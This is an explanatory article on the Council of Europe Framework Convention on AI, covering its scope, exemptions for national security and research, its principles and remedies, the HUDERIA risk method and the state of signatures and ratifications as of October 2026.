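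According to the Dutch government's treaty register, only Norway, the EU and Ukraine had made declarations about private actors by 23 October 2026. If the Convention were in force, their choices would matter for a program that ranks job applicants, for example. The Explanatory Report mentions recruitment as one of the uses that could harm human rights.

If a ministry uses the program, the declarations make no difference, because Article 3(1)(a) applies to public authorities in every party. Norway and Ukraine would each have to maintain measures on discrimination, transparency and oversight. So would the EU, within the limits of its powers, for a ministry in a member state. If the program could significantly affect human rights, the measures would also have to provide for documentation, enough information for rejected applicants to contest the decision, and a way to complain. The same would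 apply if the ministry paid a recruitment firm to run the program.

Now suppose that a supermarket chain uses the same program to hire its own staff:

- **Norway** has declared that it "shall apply" Chapters II to VI to private actors. It would owe the same kinds of measures for the supermarket as for the ministry, though it could adapt them to the risk and rely on existing laws.
- **The EU** has also undertaken to apply the chapters, but through the AI Act, with other EU law in support. The Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, so the supermarket and its supplier would find their detailed duties there, and the Act's own timetable would determine when those duties applied.
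- **Ukraine** has chosen "other appropriate measures" without naming any. It would have to address the risk of unfair rejections, but it could do so through legislation, guidance to employers or a voluntary scheme, and would then have to report on what it had done.

In all three cases, the Convention would bind the state or the EU, not the supermarket, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on national or EU law. Ukrainian law might protect the applicant just as well as Norwegian law, but the declaration does not guarantee it.

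### National security and defence

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exception covers activities by both public agencies and private contractors. The activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

The first two drafts excluded national defence but not national security as a whole. Japan asked in 2022 what the difference was, and doubted whether anyone could separate military from civilian uses while a system was still in development. The Explanatory Report bases the distinction on intended use. A system with both security and civilian uses remains covered for its civilian uses. Ordinary policing is also covered unless national security is at stake. For example, the Convention applies if the police use facial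 recognition to find a shoplifter, but the state can claim the exception if an intelligence service uses the same software to follow a suspected foreign agent.

The final wording of the national security exemption is broader than most of the options considered in December 2023. Three of the four were limited to "essential" national security interests, a word the final text omits. Two of them exempted a state's activities "if" they complied with international law, while the final text uses "with the understanding that" they do, which sounds less like a condition. Under the narrowest option, a state could have restricted particular provisions only where its activities were necessary to protect essential security interests.

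The EU had opposed an exemption for companies. However, according to Squire Patton Boggs, the Commission wanted to exempt national security, defence, law enforcement and research to bring the treaty into line with the AI Act. It did not get a general exemption for law enforcement.

CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) began its argument with the European Convention on Human Rights. CINGO later argued to the Assembly that security could justify restrictions on the treaty only where they were lawful, necessary and proportionate. Ævarsdóttir was willing to compromise over companies but not over security. She noted that the modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, applies to national security with exceptions, and that states would not have to report on their use of the AI treaty's exemption.

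The proviso about international law partly addresses this criticism. The European Court of Human Rights, for instance, can still examine secret surveillance, whether or not it involves AI. But people lose the AI treaty's own requirements, such as documentation of the system and information that would help them contest a decision. These are particularly valuable in security cases, where people often do not know that a system has assessed them.

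Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence". The drafters took the phrase from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's scope. Unlike the security exception, this exclusion is automatic and does not mention international law, although the Explanatory Report states that international law still covers military AI. Ævarsdóttir objected that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to some military activities even though the Statute contains the same words.

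### Research and frontier AI

The zero draft expressly included research in some of its principles. The July 2023 draft introduced an exemption, and the final Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". The exemption does not apply if testing or a similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would normally cover testing the recruitment program on invented applications, but not using it to reject real applicants.

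The exemption matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because developers train and test them for months before release. The definition in Article 2 is broad enough to include these models, but much of the work on them may be exempt. According to the Council of Europe, when a developer makes a system available, the system's design and development must in principle comply too. The treaty does not explain what "made available for use" means, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that a company uses only internally, for instance to write its own software.

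The limit on testing could also apply to dangerous experiments. A test in which a model acts on public websites could affect people outside the laboratory, and a serious risk of losing control of the model might be enough to end the exemption. Neither the treaty nor the commentary on Article 3 discusses such a case. Parties must exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that have arisen in research and the private sector, but the treaty does not directly require developers to disclose them.

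The Convention sets no threshold of computing power or capability above which stricter duties begin, and it has no duties specific to general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for such models. Through the EU's declaration, those rules could help to implement the treaty, but they bind companies in the EU market with or without the treaty. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has signed without making a declaration, and China took no part in the negotiations.

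The drafters were aware of the debate about advanced AI. The Explanatory Report lists the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 among the political statements that inspired the negotiations. In that declaration, made at the first AI Safety Summit, governments including those of the United States and China warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The Convention has no article on such harm. According to the Explanatory Report, the treaty deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not regulate the technology as such. A catastrophe that killed many people would affect human rights, so the risk of one is within the treaty's subject matter.

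Opinions differ on whether such general duties are adequate for the gravest risks. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, criticised the draft for having no "red lines" against unacceptable uses and predicted that countries would apply it differently. Stoyanova argues that the lack of risk categories makes the treaty more abstract but does not necessarily weaken its obligations. Neither was writing specifically about catastrophic risk, but Stoyanova's argument has some force there because Article 1 requires measures to reflect both the severity and the probability of harm, so an unlikely disaster could justify strict rules. However, each Party makes that assessment itself, and one that considers the danger remote could decide that its existing laws are enough.

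## What the Convention requires and why it is not yet in force

The Convention requires governments to have laws, institutions or other measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties are not yet binding on anyone because the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, and as of 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified it.

### General duties and principles

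Article 4 requires each Party to ensure that AI activities are consistent with the human rights obligations it already has under international and national law. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, this means a government must review its existing human rights law and check that it still works when AI is involved.

Article 5 requires parties to "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers, judicial independence or access to justice. They must also seek to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely, which was the main concern of the Committee of Ministers' 2019 declaration on manipulation. Possible measures include cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections.

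Articles 7 to 13 of the Council of Europe's treaty text contain seven principles:

| Article | Principle | What each Party must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Have measures to respect both |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements for the context and risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Ensure that those responsible answer for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
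| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | Have measures to uphold equality law and to overcome existing inequalities |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | Ensure protection and effective safeguards for individuals |
| 12 | Reliability | Promote reliability "as appropriate", for instance through quality and security requirements |
| 13 | Safe innovation | Enable supervised test environments "as appropriate" |

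The principles differ in strength. Parties must "ensure" transparency and accountability but only "promote" reliability, and Article 13 merely calls on them to act. According to the Explanatory Report, transparency can include explaining why a system produced a result, for example by listing the factors it used, as far as this is technically possible. The report also describes Article 10 as committing Parties to address structural and historical inequalities in addition to ensuring equal treatment.

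### Remedies, notice and human review

Article 14 requires Parties to ensure accessible and effective remedies when AI violates people's human rights, to the extent that their international obligations already require such remedies. Parties must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented in enough detail for affected people to contest decisions that the systems made or "substantially informed". Affected people must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Each Party decides what counts as a significant effect and when a system has substantially informed a decision.

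Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The negotiators removed human review from the text, but the Explanatory Report partly restores it. According to the report, the safeguards should include human oversight, such as review of a decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the reviewers should have the training and authority they need, and the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override.

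Parties must also seek to ensure, "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are interacting with an AI system and not a human. A chatbot on a government website would normally require such a notice. But suppose a welfare agency uses machine learning to score benefit claims for likely fraud, and officials investigate the claimants with the highest scores. These claimants never interact with the system, so the notice rule probably does not help them. Article 14 may entitle them to information, but only "where appropriate and applicable". The non-binding CM/Rec(2020)1 is clearer than the treaty here, since under it these claimants should learn of the algorithm from the first contact.

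### Risk management and HUDERIA

Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems throughout their lifecycle. The measures must consider how severe and likely the harm is, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also include consulting affected people and testing systems before first use. A Party can meet these requirements by sorting systems into risk categories in law, by making operators assess their own systems, or both.

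Each Party must also assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure against uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself does not ban any use, and a government that considers a use unacceptable could still choose a lesser measure. The Explanatory Report recommends that any ban be open to review and reversal.

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's risk assessment method, offers one way to carry out Article 16. It grew out of work that the Alan Turing Institute did for CAHAI. The CAI adopted the methodology at its plenary of 26 to 28 November 2024, half a year after the treaty, and planned to add a "HUDERIA Model" with practical tools. The method has four main elements, which the welfare agency could apply as follows:

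1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The agency describes the system's purpose, data and setting, looks for risk factors and decides whether a fuller assessment is necessary. Here it would be, because claimants depend on the payments and cannot go elsewhere.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The agency asks claimants, caseworkers and welfare advisers what could go wrong. They might point out that irregular working hours make honest claims look suspicious.
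3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The agency estimates the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm. A wrongly suspended payment may be easy to restore, but an eviction that follows from it is not.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The agency tries first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, and finally to repair or compensate for what remains. It could drop postcodes from the data, forbid officials to suspend payments on the basis of a score alone, and create a quick appeal.

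The agency would then repeat the assessment when the system, its data or benefit law changed. The order matters because the agency can learn from the first step that the system is unsuitable before paying for it. But HUDERIA sets no level of error or discrimination above which the agency must abandon the project, so the outcome depends heavily on who carries out the assessment and whether anyone checks it.

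### How much legal force the duties have

Most of the articles require Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. Existing laws and guidance can count, so a state could ratify the Convention without changing any of its laws. But existing measures must still achieve what each article requires. If a country's law gave claimants no way to contest a fraud score that led to the loss of a benefit, maintaining that law would not satisfy Article 14.

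Critics also cite the statement in the Explanatory Report that the Convention is not intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. However, the same paragraph describes Chapters II to VI as containing "legally binding obligations", and the commentary on Article 14 refers to "specific new obligations". The treaty adds procedures for protecting existing rights, such as duties to document AI systems and reassess their risks over time, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not list. "As appropriate" is a more serious weakness, because it lets a Party decide whether to act at all. Parties cannot, however, opt out of individual articles. The only reservation allowed is for federal states whose central government lacks power over some of the subjects the treaty covers.

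Stoyanova shows that the early drafts were much more specific. They gave people a right of access to records about a system's use and a right to human review. The zero draft also required public authorities to have a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate. It set out three levels of risk, with bans at the highest, and provided for national supervisory authorities, which the negotiators replaced with "oversight mechanisms".

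Even so, Stoyanova argues from a comparison with the AI Act that the Convention's more abstract text need not impose weaker duties. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in a sensitive field such as asylum is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares a human assessment. These exceptions, which the Convention's general obligations lack, are vague, and a company or authority could use them to avoid the Act's strictest duties.

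The argument is sound for Article 4 and the principles but weaker for remedies, because Articles 14 and 15 have their own thresholds of significance. Stoyanova also criticises these thresholds, since human rights law requires remedies for minor interferences too. The comparison does not favour the Convention for the fraud score either. Article 6(3) of the Act does not exempt systems that profile people, so if the scoring system falls within one of the Act's listed fields, it remains high-risk and subject to detailed rules.

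Courts could give the general wording more weight. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention. When Stoyanova wrote, it had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system, and its closest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition. National courts can also use other legal texts to interpret rights. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government's use of SyRI, a system that linked personal data to find likely welfare fraud, because the legislation violated the right to private life. The court used the principles of EU data protection law to interpret that right. A judge in a similar case could use the Convention's principles on transparency and risk, but would not have to.

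### Oversight without a court

The Convention leaves most enforcement to national bodies. Under Article 26, each Party must have at least one mechanism to oversee compliance, which must be independent and have the necessary expertise, powers and resources. A Party may give the task to an existing body, such as a data protection authority, and the Explanatory Report allows oversight functions within government departments. The Explanatory Report describes independence as distance from the executive and the legislature, but Stoyanova notes that it does not mention distance from companies, which can have considerable influence over technical standards.

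The treaty does not specify what these bodies can do when they find a violation. The modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, is stronger on this point because it lets supervisory authorities issue decisions, impose administrative sanctions and take part in legal proceedings.

Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the Conference will decide. The Conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding. It has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks for a meeting.

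Article 29 requires Parties that disagree about the treaty to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means, which may include the Conference. The treaty has no court and no procedure for complaints by individuals. Someone whose rights an AI system has violated must first use national remedies. In a Council of Europe member state, they can then apply to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Canadians and Americans would have no equivalent under this treaty. A Party can withdraw with a little over three months' notice.

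### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The first ten signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) also lists Montenegro among them, but the Dutch government's treaty register dates its signature to November. Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay and Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in 2025, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania in the first half of 2026. This makes 21 signatories: 15 member states of the Council of Europe, five other states and the EU. Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed by 23 October 2026.

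Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force. The EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, during the annual session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but its 27 member states are not currently candidates for the three that must come from Council of Europe members. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, but the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that only the Union should become a Party. The three ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 Council of Europe members. Fifteen of these have signed the Convention, while Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye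 have not.

Under Article 30, a three-month waiting period begins once both conditions are met, and the Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends. For example, if Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Japan completed their ratifications on 15 December 2026, the period would end on 15 March 2027 and the Convention would enter into force on 1 April.

The Convention did not take effect in November 2025, contrary to some accounts. For that to happen, five signatories would have had to ratify it by the end of July 2025, and the Dutch register lists no ratification before the EU's in May 2026.

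Switzerland has the clearest published plan. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Convention and ordered a draft of the necessary legal changes for consultation by the end of 2026, so parliamentary approval is unlikely to come soon. The United Kingdom said on signing that it would strengthen existing laws after ratification, but gave no date. Norway's choice to apply the treaty's main chapters to companies may require more preparation than the other option the treaty allows. The United States signed under President Biden, but in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The Convention creates no such control, but the statement makes early US ratification less likely.

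The delay is not unusual for a Council of Europe treaty. Convention 108 opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985. But AI is changing much faster than data processing did then, and the two-year deadline for a first report begins only when a signatory becomes a Party.

### How the EU applies it through the AI Act

The European Parliament consented to ratification on 11 March 2026, and governments approved it in the Council decision of 21 April. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, and describes the Convention as a global baseline that EU law exceeds.

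Under Article 27, EU member states apply EU rules in their relations with each other, as long as they respect the treaty's object and purpose. The same applies to other Parties as far as EU rules bind them, for instance because they participate in the internal market. The treaty applies fully in relations with all other Parties. The Council decision lists legislation on data protection, discrimination and political advertising among the EU laws that will implement the Convention alongside the AI Act.

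The Commission argued that the Act already covers most of the Convention's principles in more detail. Since the Act also binds companies directly, ratification changes little for them at first. Ratification could matter more if the EU weakened its own rules, because treaties the EU concludes take precedence over its ordinary legislation once they are in force.

Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that in June 2026 the Parliament approved a package that delays the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. If the Convention entered into force before those obligations applied, the EU would have to rely more on its other laws to protect people such as the benefit claimants. The Convention probably allows this, since it sets no date by which particular safeguards must exist.

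The EU also wants considerable influence over the treaty's follow-up. It will seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If every other Party had one vote, the EU would have 27 of 31 votes with four other Parties, and 27 of 47 even if all the current signatories ratified. The other Parties can resist, because the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. If the EU did not get these votes, the Commission should propose letting member states join too. This would give the treaty many more Parties, but probably too late to help it enter into force, since the Conference will not exist until the treaty is in force.

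### Other international texts on AI

The negotiators took into account texts from the OECD, UNESCO and the G7, none of which is a treaty. The OECD's 2019 AI principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI are addressed mainly to governments, which committed to them politically but not legally. The G7's 2023 code of conduct is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop advanced AI. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted without a vote in March 2024, is also non-binding.

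UNESCO's recommendation has a much wider reach than the Convention, since nearly every country belongs to UNESCO. Unlike the recommendation, the Convention will be legally binding, so a Party that fails to carry it out will break international law, and other Parties will be able to demand an explanation. It will take effect after four more signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe member states, ratify it.
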